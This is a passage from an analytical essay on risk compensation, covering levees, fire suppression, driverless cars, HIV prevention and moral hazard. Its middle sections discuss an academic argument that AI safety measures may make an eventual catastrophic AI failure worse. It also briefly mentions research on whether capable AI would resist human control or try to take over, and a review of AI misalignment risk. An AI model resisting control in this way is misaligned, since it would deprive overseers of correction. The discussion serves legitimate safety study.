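Rules can also encourage building behind levees. In *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on the Mississippi floods, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that floodplain management behind a levee stops once the levee meets the requirements of the federal flood-insurance programme. Developers can then build as if the floodplain no longer existed, because the law in effect treats a small chance of flooding as zero.

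Official flood maps draw a similar line, but the evidence that they attract building is weaker. The maps mark land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, or 26% over a 30-year mortgage. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, found that 24% of developed land in the counties they studied lay within 250 metres outside that line. They take this as a sign that the maps encourage people to build just beyond the regulated zone. But between 2001 and 2019 developed land grew by 18% in that strip and by 17 to 20% in the zones further out. If the line attracted builders, development there should have grown noticeably faster than elsewhere. The 24% may instead reflect towns that grew up near rivers long before anyone mapped the floodplain.

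None of this shows that levees do more harm than good on average. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) estimates that they reduce flood losses by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder in metropolitan areas. A study led by the University of California, Davis, found that levees in one district along the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year. It also found that when levees fail or water flows over them, the long-term damage can be far worse than if they had never been built.

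A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 houses stand on a floodplain that floods once every 20 years, and each flood does $50,000 of damage per house. Each flood then costs $50 million, or $2.5 million a year on average. A levee reduces flooding to once a century, but people build 500 more houses, and the floods that still get through are deeper and do $100,000 of damage per house. The average cost falls to $1.5 million a year, but a single flood now costs $150 million, three times as much as before. Whether this trade is good for the town depends largely on whether it could recover from a flood that expensive.

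Some protection fails in smaller pieces instead of all at once. If a flood barrier on one house is badly fitted, the neighbours' barriers stay in place. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* also finds savings in the tens of thousands of dollars per policyholder where communities tell residents how to protect their own property.

### Fuel in a protected forest

The levee effect depends on people building more behind the levee, but fire suppression can make the worst fires bigger even if nobody changes their behaviour, because in some forests fuel builds up when fires are put out.

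Suppose a forest gains one tonne of dry fuel per hectare each year, and every ten years lightning starts a fire that burns all of it. Each fire then burns ten tonnes per hectare. If a fire service puts out nine fires in every ten, a fire escapes once a century and burns 100 tonnes per hectare, so the same amount of fuel burns per century as before. Suppose also that damage rises with the square of the fuel burnt, because hotter fires kill more of the mature trees and are harder to contain. The century's damage is then ten times what it would have been with no fire service.

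Suppression does less harm in real forests than in this example, since dead wood rots and some kinds of forest rarely burn anyway. But it also has a selection effect that the example leaves out. Fires are easiest to put out in mild weather, so the ones that escape tend to burn in hot, dry and windy conditions. Suppression can therefore make the average surviving fire more severe even if no extra fuel builds up. Forest managers can reduce both problems by deliberately lighting fires in mild weather or letting some natural ones burn.

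A guardian would store up danger in this way only if the small disasters it prevented would otherwise have used up the cause of larger ones. Many small disasters don't do this; preventing a car crash today, for example, doesn't make tomorrow's crashes worse.

### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a much more general argument in *AI Safety* that protection can make the final disaster worse. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. She might break a few bones if she falls now, but she might die if she falls later, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

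They argue that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen at some point. For AI they define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
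- **Common decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not provide the safety measures. The argument only requires later failures to be worse than earlier ones on average. A fall from higher up a cliff is worse on average, even though spikes or pillows at the bottom could occasionally make a low fall worse than a high one.

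The argument also isn't meant to apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, so the premises about growing danger fail there. For AI, others also hold that damage grows with power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, finds this idea in the arguments of three speakers, who reason that an AI operating on the scale of a civilisation could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

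The comparison premise also excludes some measures that people would ordinarily call AI safety. The argument does not count against a ban on building more powerful systems, because a ban limits how bad a failure could be, just as refusing to let the climber go any higher limits the height of the fall. The argument applies to measures that make it easier to keep building more powerful systems. In the safety-performance model, for example, AI companies respond to safer methods by building more capable systems.

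Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. It is not enough for them to say that safety measures will make disasters rarer, because on this argument a longer wait just means a more powerful AI when the disaster comes. They have to claim that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this:

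- **Bottlenecking:** every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as the people who write the code or the device that cuts the power. There is a realistic limit to how reliable these can be.
- **The perfection barrier:** each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage takes no such precision.
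- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** even if an AI's ability to keep people safe matched its ability to harm them on average, the balance would vary. One bad moment could be enough, and the later it came, the more damage it would do.

The perfection barrier matters most for a near-perfect guardian, because it suggests that the last small fraction of risk may be the hardest to remove. But a superintelligence might have rapidly growing resources to devote to removing it. Suppose each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 20 times as much effort, and the available effort doubles every year. The failure rate then falls tenfold about every 4.3 years, which would more than offset any danger that grew by less than 70% a year. So the dartboard comparison implies that safety takes a great deal of effort, but it doesn't show that danger must grow faster than protection improves.

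A small remaining risk does not make failure certain either. A guardian with a constant 1% chance of failing each year will almost surely fail eventually. But if the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance that it ever fails is only about 9.5%, even though the risk never reaches zero. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that bottlenecks keep the failure rate above some minimum, which would make eventual failure certain again. Much of the dispute with optimists is therefore about whether there is such a minimum and how low it is. If it were one failure in a million years, eventual failure would be certain in theory but would hardly matter to anyone now alive.

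Mitigators accept that the climber will fall and try to soften the landing, for instance with a net. Their approach challenges the premise that higher falls are worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation meets the same obstacles, perhaps in a harsher form. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but undoing them takes extremely fine control, and nothing brings back the dead. They add that mitigation might spread failures out over time. If damage grows with the square of an AI's power, one failure at power 5 and another at power 15 do more damage than two at power 10, since 25 + 225 is more than 100 + 100.

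They concede that it might be a great idea to give the climber handles fixed to the rock, which would help her get higher and which she could also grab as she fell. The AI equivalent would be a safeguard that also left people able to limit the damage after a failure. For the 1,000 towns, this might mean keeping some local protectors in working order under the shared guardian.

Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. Some think that people would learn from it, and others that AI's benefits before the disaster might outweigh the disaster. A third objection uses the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, because that attack is now on the town, but you should obviously still save the village.

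Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but the village example seems to threaten the getting-worse premise instead, because saving the village makes the first disaster bigger but leaves the world better off. They respond that AI differs from the example, because an early failure might make later ones less likely and we cannot be sure that Armageddon is coming anyway. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on how early failures affect later ones. They acknowledge that the question is complicated if humanity has already passed a point of no return.

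In a related paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raised doubts about the ways humanity might survive very powerful AI. Rory Svarc of Arb Research replied that they had not shown that such systems would conflict destructively with people. In their reply to critics, they defended their challenges to alignment, including the claim that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. If Svarc is right, the climber may not be doomed. Dung and Mai address the bottleneck argument directly and accept that no safety technique can be arbitrarily reliable. They conclude that developers should combine techniques with different weaknesses, which is nearly the opposite of withholding the chalk.

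### When is it better to delay a disaster?

A short calculation shows when better protection helps and when it only makes the eventual disaster worse. Suppose a failure today would cause a loss of 1, and that the potential loss grows at a rate *g* per year. The guardian has a constant chance of failing, *λ* per year, and its first failure is final. We discount losses at a rate *d*, so a loss counts for less the further in the future it is.

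The chance density of a first failure at time *t* is *λe*^(−*λt*). The loss by then has grown to *e*^(*gt*), and discounting multiplies it by *e*^(−*dt*). Multiplying these together and adding up over all future times gives

Expected loss = ∫₀^∞ *λe*^(−(*λ* + *d* − *g*)*t*) d*t* = *λ* / (*λ* + *d* − *g*)

This holds as long as *λ* + *d* is greater than *g*. Otherwise the sum has no finite value.

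If the discount rate *d* is higher than the danger's growth rate *g*, a lower failure rate always reduces the expected loss. If *g* is higher, a lower failure rate increases it. If they are equal, the expected loss is 1 for any imperfect guardian. The table uses a discount rate of 3% throughout, and its last column assumes that the potential loss stops growing once it reaches 100 times its starting size.

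| Failure rate *λ* | Danger grows at 2% | Danger grows at 4% | Danger grows at 4%, up to 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| 1% | 0.50 | no finite value | 1.40 |
| 0.5% | 0.33 | no finite value | 1.03 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | no finite value | 0.29 |

Improving the guardian helps if danger grows at 2%, but at 4% Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion follows, and each improvement makes things worse. Even then, a typical future need not be terrible. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance of getting through the next century safely. The average harm is infinite because it includes very late failures, which are very unlikely but would be almost unimaginably large.

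The last column is probably closer to the truth, because people and places are finite. The expected loss rises and then falls, much as total harm did when exposure had a ceiling. A guardian that fails less than about once in 200 years is then better than having the disaster immediately. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if damage had a limit, their argument would apply only until AI reached it. But they doubt there is such a limit for AI, since it might do worse things than kill everyone, such as torturing people forever.

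Faster growth makes the requirement stricter. If the danger doubled every year and still stopped at 100 times its starting size, it would reach that ceiling in less than seven years. The guardian would then have to fail less often than about once in 2,800 years to improve on an immediate disaster.

The calculation behind these results leaves out everything good that happens while the guardian is working, and those benefits could easily justify some extra risk. It also assumes that there is no recovery after a failure and that the guardian never improves. The discount rate is disputed too, since many philosophers deny that suffering matters less because it comes later. If *d* is zero and there is no ceiling, any steady growth in danger makes delay worse.

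The assumption most relevant to recklessness is that *g* does not depend on *λ*. If people respond to a better guardian by developing dangerous technologies faster, *g* rises as *λ* falls. For example, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 2% would reduce the expected loss from 0.91 to 0.67 if danger kept growing at 2% a year. But if the better protection made people reckless enough to raise that growth to 4%, and there were no ceiling, the expected loss would rise to 2. Recklessness can therefore make a worthwhile delay harmful. A perfect guardian avoids this problem because the disaster never happens when *λ* is exactly zero.

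Checking that a guardian was reliable enough would be very hard. Ruling out a constant failure rate above once in 1,000 years with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of observation without a failure. Developers would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would resist human control or try to take over.

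Present AI is nowhere near this standard. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the AI company Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They judged the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

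## Two cases of nearly complete protection: driverless cars and HIV prevention

Two existing technologies each come close to complete protection against a single harm, though no present AI could guard people against every catastrophe. A driverless taxi does all the work of avoiding a crash, and an injection every six months prevents almost all HIV infections. Both followed weaker kinds of protection that still relied on the user, so we can compare how much harm carelessness does under each kind.

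### Who has to watch the road

Many new cars can steer and control their speed on a highway, and Ford's BlueCruise lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. This is Level 2, or partial, automation, and the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 4 car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on particular streets, and nobody inside has to supervise it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 2 has its own risks because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much.

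In a Level 2 car, the driver's attention is part of the protection. Suppose the car fails to detect one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and an attentive driver catches 99% of these misses. Together they miss one stopped vehicle in 100,000. If she looks away 30% of the time and catches nothing during that time, they miss about one in 3,300, or 31 times as many. Her carelessness raises the failure rate, which the harm formula treated as set by the protector.

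A passenger in a driverless car doesn't catch any of the hazards the car misses, even when she is watching the road, so falling asleep doesn't add to her risk. But the car then has to be safe enough without her help. If it overlooked one stopped vehicle in 1,000, she would be in far more danger than the attentive driver with Level 2 assistance.

### Inattention in cars that need a driver

Drivers pay less attention with Level 2 automation. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group's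 distraction stayed about the same all month, at more than 30% of the time.

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study in which drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month of using Pilot Assist. By the end of the month, they were also more than 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when they drove manually.

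Warnings are of limited help because drivers learn how they work. In a second study that IIHS describes, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove just over 12,000 miles with it. The system reminded them to pay attention if it did not detect their hands on the wheel, and its alarms escalated if they did not respond. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the alarms escalated, and some went straight back to what they had been doing.

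These samples are small, but naturalistic studies, which record people's ordinary driving, have found similar results. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, analysed four such datasets. Drivers did things unrelated to driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 was active than when it was available but off. Some of this difference may arise because people switch the system on when the road is easy, which is also when they would feel most free to pick up a phone.

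A driver who takes her eyes off the road for two seconds is twice as likely to crash or nearly crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). Crash records don't show that cars with Level 2 automation crash more, as this finding might lead one to expect, but they don't show a clear benefit either.

IIHS (2024) summarised two studies of the same BMW and Nissan models, one using insurance claims and the other police reports. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but adding partial automation brought no further reduction. In the police reports, Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those with everything except lane centring had 54% fewer. But partial automation's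 advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use the system. It was greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

This result could occur if inattention cancelled the benefit of partial automation, as in the rows of the earlier table where harm stayed at 1. It could also occur if the system did little or people hardly used it. Neither study's data showed whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were between five and eleven years old.

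The success of emergency braking is easier to interpret. Like an airbag, it acts only when a crash is close, so it doesn't make everyday driving easier and gives drivers little reason to change how they drive.

Two crashes in 2024 show that a driver's inattention while using Level 2 automation can kill people in other cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each, a Ford running BlueCruise hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. The driver in San Antonio was distracted by the car's own screen. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired, probably using her phone, and travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. Both drivers had minor injuries, but three people in the stationary cars died.

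Ford's cars used a camera pointed at the driver's face to check whether the driver was watching the road. But a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, and the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the same line of sight. In both crashes, the vehicle just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle, so an attentive driver might well have avoided it too. Two crashes are too few to show how often this happens.

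### Inattention in cars that do not need one

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs the largest fleet of driverless cars with published mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million of its driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas and years. The comparison excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Per million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes involving injury was 81% lower.

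Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To compare the two, Teoh and his two co-authors had to judge from the companies' descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

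Nobody died in a Waymo crash during the study, but this means little because, at the human rate, only about one vehicle would have been involved in a fatal crash over 50 million miles.

Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of about 58). The company has an interest in the result, but anyone can download the data, and it uses the same method as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for unreported injuries. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to assess deaths separately.

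The table gives Waymo's figures for the main types of crash in which somebody was hurt.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of the roughly 180 injury crashes that Waymo still had, and in most rear-end crashes another vehicle hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo, and two in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all American operators of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times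 it was struck, whereas for human drivers the ratio is one to one. Much of the remaining danger to passengers therefore comes from other drivers, whom the technology does not control.

People outside the car are still at risk too, though less than before. Teoh and colleagues found signs of improvement for every group except cyclists, but the cyclist result was based on only three crashes. In Waymo's larger and more recent data, crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less common than with human drivers.

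Part of the fall in injuries comes from driverless cars often travelling empty rather than from better driving. In Jang's comparison, 66% of crashes of human-driven cars hurt somebody, compared with 28% of driverless ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. But crashes in which any airbag went off were also 82% rarer, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's improvement.

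Empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles now carry no passenger. If each passenger mile requires almost one empty mile, the 82% reduction per mile shrinks to about 64% per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves.

The effect of a Waymo ride on crashes depends on what it replaces. If it replaces a trip with a human driver, the miles would have to grow about 5.6 times to cancel the benefit, but if it replaces a train ride or a walk, every additional mile adds some danger. People can therefore increase their exposure just by taking more taxis, without behaving recklessly. For this reason, Waymo uses the wrong test when it argues that its cars could raise the total number of crashes only by increasing all driving by more than 80%.

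The studies of distraction and the two fatal crashes give decent support to the claim that inattention is harmful with driver assistance, although the crash rates for Level 2 are ambiguous. Inattention is probably harmless during a ride in a driverless car, because passengers have no controls to neglect and the cars, without any help from them, crash much less than human drivers do. But nobody seems to have compared attentive passengers with sleepy ones, and passengers might still drive worse when they next have to.

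Other kinds of carelessness can still hurt a passenger in a driverless car. Teoh and colleagues counted 33 occupied Waymos in driverless crashes, and in five of them at least one person wasn't wearing a seat belt. Riding without one would be unsafe even in a car that never caused a crash, as long as other cars could hit it. A passenger can also open a door into the path of a cyclist. And people outside might step into the road more freely because driverless cars are cautious, which would be safe in front of those cars but dangerous in front of a human driver in the next lane.

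### From a daily pill to two injections a year

HIV prevention also required people to do part of the work at first, and later much less. In the iPrEx trial of preventive drugs, known as pre-exposure prophylaxis or PrEP, 2,499 transgender women and men who have sex with men received either a daily pill or a placebo. The results, published in 2010, showed that the pill reduced infections by 44%. Many participants had not taken it regularly, and the risk was more than 90% lower among those who had the drug in their blood. Forgetting the pill weakens PrEP's protection much as looking away from the road weakens the protection of Level 2 automation.

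The English PROUD trial, published in 2015, found a much larger effect in 544 men who have sex with men. Half could start the pills at once, and the other half had to wait a year. Three men in the first group and 20 in the second caught HIV, an 86% reduction after the researchers adjusted for length of follow-up.

A nurse injects lenacapavir under the skin every six months, so users have no daily pill to remember. In the PURPOSE 1 trial, among adolescent girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 participants who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received the standard daily pill, largely because few of them took it consistently. PURPOSE 2 enrolled mostly men who have sex with men and transgender people. Two of the 2,179 participants on lenacapavir caught HIV, as did nine of the 1,086 on the pill. The infection rate with lenacapavir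 was 96% lower than the researchers estimated it would have been without PrEP. The main results of both trials appeared in 2024, and American regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025.

PURPOSE 1 recorded no infections among 2,134 participants, but the true risk over the course of the trial could still have been as high as about one in 700. People can also miss an injection, and a few will be exposed to a strain of the virus that resists the drug.

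### Where the cost went

The lenacapavir trials cannot show how much more risk people take when they feel this safe, because every participant knew they were getting some active drug. PROUD is more informative because its participants knew whether they had PrEP, which solves the problem that Dunn and Glidden identified in placebo-controlled trials. Some of the men who started at once reported more partners without condoms, but the two groups caught other sexually transmitted infections at similar rates. Many of these men were already taking large risks when they joined, so they may have had less room to increase their risk than other people.

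Studies of PrEP in ordinary use find more change. Traeger and colleagues followed 2,981 PrEP users in the Australian state of Victoria and reported their results in 2019. Among participants with earlier test records, diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections rose by 41% after they joined the study. PrEP users have frequent check-ups, which find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed, and adjusting for this reduced the increase to 12%. A quarter of the participants accounted for about three-quarters of the infections, so an average is a poor guide to any one participant.

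Condom use changed more than that. Holt and colleagues surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney who had casual partners. Between 2013 and 2017, the share who took PrEP rose from 2% to 24%, and the share who always used condoms fell from 46% to 31%. Condom use was already falling before PrEP arrived, so PrEP may not have caused the whole drop.

In New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, new HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men still fell by a quarter, from 295 to 221 a year, after the health service introduced PrEP on a large scale. The harm formula explains why. When protection cuts the risk by 96%, people would have to expose themselves 25 times as much to cancel the benefit, and the Australian figures show no sign of an increase that large. With the 44% reduction in iPrEx, about 1.8 times as much exposure would have been enough.

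PrEP does not protect against gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis, so any extra exposure to them causes extra harm. Condoms give moderate protection against these infections and HIV, so a man who replaces condoms with PrEP is much safer from HIV but less safe from the other three. Some of the added harm falls on his partners, who may not have chosen the swap. The swap is probably still a good one, since HIV infection lasts for life while antibiotics usually cure the others, but untreated syphilis can cause brain damage and, in pregnancy, kill the baby.

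Doctors have since tried to extend protection to bacterial sexually transmitted infections with doxycycline, an old antibiotic that people can take within three days after sex. In an American trial published in 2023, it reduced these infections by about two-thirds, and it worked better against chlamydia and syphilis than against gonorrhoea. It did not clearly help in a Kenyan trial among young women, where hair samples suggested that few had taken it.

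Results outside trials are mixed. Sankaran and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after San Francisco began recommending doxycycline, chlamydia and early syphilis among men who have sex with men and transgender women fell to about half of what earlier trends predicted, while gonorrhoea was about a quarter higher than predicted. Among PrEP users in a large Californian health system, Traeger and colleagues found that chlamydia and syphilis each fell by about 80% in people who received doxycycline, but gonorrhoea fell by only 12%. Many strains of gonorrhoea already resist this family of antibiotics.

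It is unclear whether people took more risks because of doxycycline. Even if they did not, gonorrhoea, the infection it prevents least well, now makes up a larger share of the remaining infections. Doxycycline may also do harm that more careful behaviour by its users would not prevent, because wide use of an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never took it.

### Help from outside the protection

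In both cases, other people can help when the protection fails. Waymo's cars can request guidance from remote staff in unusual situations, and ambulance crews and hospitals treat people the cars injure. Society can also withdraw the technology. Waymo's rival Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and its passengers found other ways to travel. Someone who catches HIV despite PrEP can take drugs that usually allow a near-normal lifespan.

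These rescuers keep the loss from each failure small, which makes it less risky for people to rely on the protection. If a single superintelligent guardian replaced them all, failures at the same rate could do far more harm. A record of 271 million miles also can't rule out a software fault that disables every car in a fleet on the same day.

Both protections are also narrow. PrEP did not protect against gonorrhoea, so its users could trade a lower risk of HIV for a higher risk of gonorrhoea. A guardian that protected people from everything would leave no other harm for the risk to shift to. But narrow protection also gives people reasons to stay careful. A Waymo passenger can sleep through the ride, but she still has to look both ways when she crosses the street afterwards. Neither case can show how people would behave if nothing could hurt them.

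## The conditions under which recklessness would cost nothing

If nothing could hurt people, it might not matter how carelessly they behaved. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

- **Costs:** a reckless act costs something only if it harms the reckless person, harms somebody else or uses up resources on a rescue.
- **Prevention:** the guardian prevents all harm to everyone.
- **Cheap help:** the guardian's help costs almost nothing.
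- **Nothing else at stake:** nothing else of value depends on people being careful.

If all four premises are true, recklessness costs almost nothing, or nothing if the help is completely free. The last premise concerns skill, character and independence, which depend more on habits than on single acts. The other three are easier to test because they concern only accidents, rescues and the people involved.

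### What preventing all harm would involve

The premise about prevention describes a guardian that, unlike real protectors, never fails and leaves no gap like the one that exposed PrEP users to gonorrhoea. The perfection barrier may make such a guardian impossible to build, but even someone who could build it would first have to decide what counts as harm.

Many philosophers follow Joel Feinberg in treating harm as a setback to a person's interests. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, compares two tests for such a setback. On the counterfactual test, which Feinberg favoured, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been without it. On the historical test, which Perry prefers, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before.

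The tests give different results when a careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The passenger is worse off than before the taxi ride, but much better off than if the driver had been careful. The tests also give different results when a kidnapper detains a beauty contestant until the contest is over. She would have won a million dollars, so she is worse off than if she had not been kidnapped, but Feinberg judged that she is no worse off than before.

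A guardian that passed only one of these tests could still do terrible things. It could pass the counterfactual test while breaking people's legs to keep them off dangerous roads, or, if Feinberg is right about the contestant, pass the historical test while keeping everyone locked up. The premise therefore requires a guardian that leaves nobody worse off on either test. One that gently stopped a speeding car just before it hit someone would probably qualify.

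Some setbacks have nothing to do with danger. If two people apply for the same job, no guardian can save both of them from disappointment. A woman who stakes her savings on a rash business may lose them to a better competitor. The guardian would have to forbid the business or compensate her for the loss, and somebody would have to fund the compensation. It is plausible that a guardian could prevent every accident, attack and disease, but financial recklessness might still cost something.

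Fear is another difficulty, especially for a hidden guardian. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. No bullet fires. If the housemate tells her the next morning, she may be distressed, buy a lock or move out. If a hidden guardian had made sure the gun could not fire, she would not know, and would probably still buy the lock. If she knew about the guardian, she would have much less reason to be afraid, although a car that stops an inch from your knees might be frightening even when you know it will stop. A known guardian therefore comes closer to preventing all harm than a hidden one of equal power.

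### Overuse when help is free

Free help can be wasteful even if it always works. Pauly worried that patients with complete insurance would use some care that was worth less to them than it cost to provide. Nyman (1999) explains in *The Welfare Economics of Insurance Contracts That Pay Off by Reducing Price* that Pauly measured this waste as the cost of the extra care minus its value to the people who used it.

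The same method works for rescues. Suppose people call on the guardian *Q* = 100 − *P* times a year, where *P* is the price they pay for each call, and that each call costs *c* to answer. If people had to pay the full cost, they would make 100 − *c* calls, each worth at least *c* to them. If calls are free, they make 100. The extra *c* calls are worth anything from *c* down to nothing, or *c*/2 on average, so together they are worth *c*²/2. They cost *c*² to answer, and the difference is the waste:

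Waste = *c*² − *c*²/2 = *c*²/2

| Cost per call, *c* | Calls if people pay the cost | Calls if they are free | Cost of all free calls | Waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 4 | 96 | 100 | 400 | 8 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the cost per call falls to a tenth, the waste falls to a hundredth, because people make only a tenth as many calls that they would not have paid for, and each of those wastes only a tenth as much. The guardian still spends 400 on answering calls, but nearly all of that goes on help that people value at more than its cost. This is good evidence for the premise about cheap help, since the waste can be tiny even when the guardian's help is not free.

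The result depends on demand having a limit. Here nobody wants more than 100 rescues, however cheap they are. If cheap rescue attracted a hundred times as many people, each with the same demand, the waste at a cost of 4 would rise back to 800. This is the same problem as exposure without a limit, except that the loss is spending on rescues and nobody gets hurt.

The cost per call also includes whatever else the guardian could have done with the same resources. A superintelligence might need only a second of computing to stop a car, but if it could have spent that second on medical research, the cost of the rescue is the research it gave up. Recklessness would cost nothing only if the guardian had computing power, energy and machines to spare after doing everything else worth doing.

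Nyman argues that Pauly's method exaggerates the waste. In his example, one person in ten falls ill. An ill person buys $10,000 of care without insurance, but uses $20,000 when insurance makes care free. Everyone pays a $2,000 premium, so nine healthy people contribute $18,000 toward each ill person's care. If they had given her the $18,000 in cash instead, she might have spent some of it on extra care at full price. The extra care she would have bought this way is worth its price, and only the rest is waste.

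Grignon, Hurley and colleagues' history of this dispute, also titled *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, describes Nyman as questioning whether moral hazard is a hazard at all. His point applies to rescue too. A poor fisherman who starts calling the lifeboat once it is free is not necessarily overusing it, because he might have paid for it before if he had been richer. If so, free rescue wastes less than the table shows.

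### The Samaritan's dilemma

In a 1975 essay, the economist James Buchanan described the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which somebody wants to help people in need, but the help gives them less reason to look after themselves. According to ProMarket, economists usually apply the phrase to people who receive money and do not use it to improve their situation.

Suppose a climber would get 3 units of extra enjoyment from a dangerous route on which he is sure to get stuck. A volunteer loses 5 by rescuing him. If she leaves him there, he loses 10, and she loses 8 because she can't bear to watch. Once he is stuck, she prefers to rescue him, and because he knows this, he takes the dangerous route. Together they end up 2 worse off than if he had climbed carefully. The volunteer could deter him by convincing him that she would leave him there, but he knows she wouldn't.

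Buchanan thought that helpers needed "strategic courage", the resolve to refuse help now so that people behave better later. If the volunteer loses nothing by rescuing the climber, she no longer needs that resolve, because the climber gains 3 and refusing to help would only make things worse. A helper with unlimited means therefore avoids the part of the dilemma that comes from the burden of helping.

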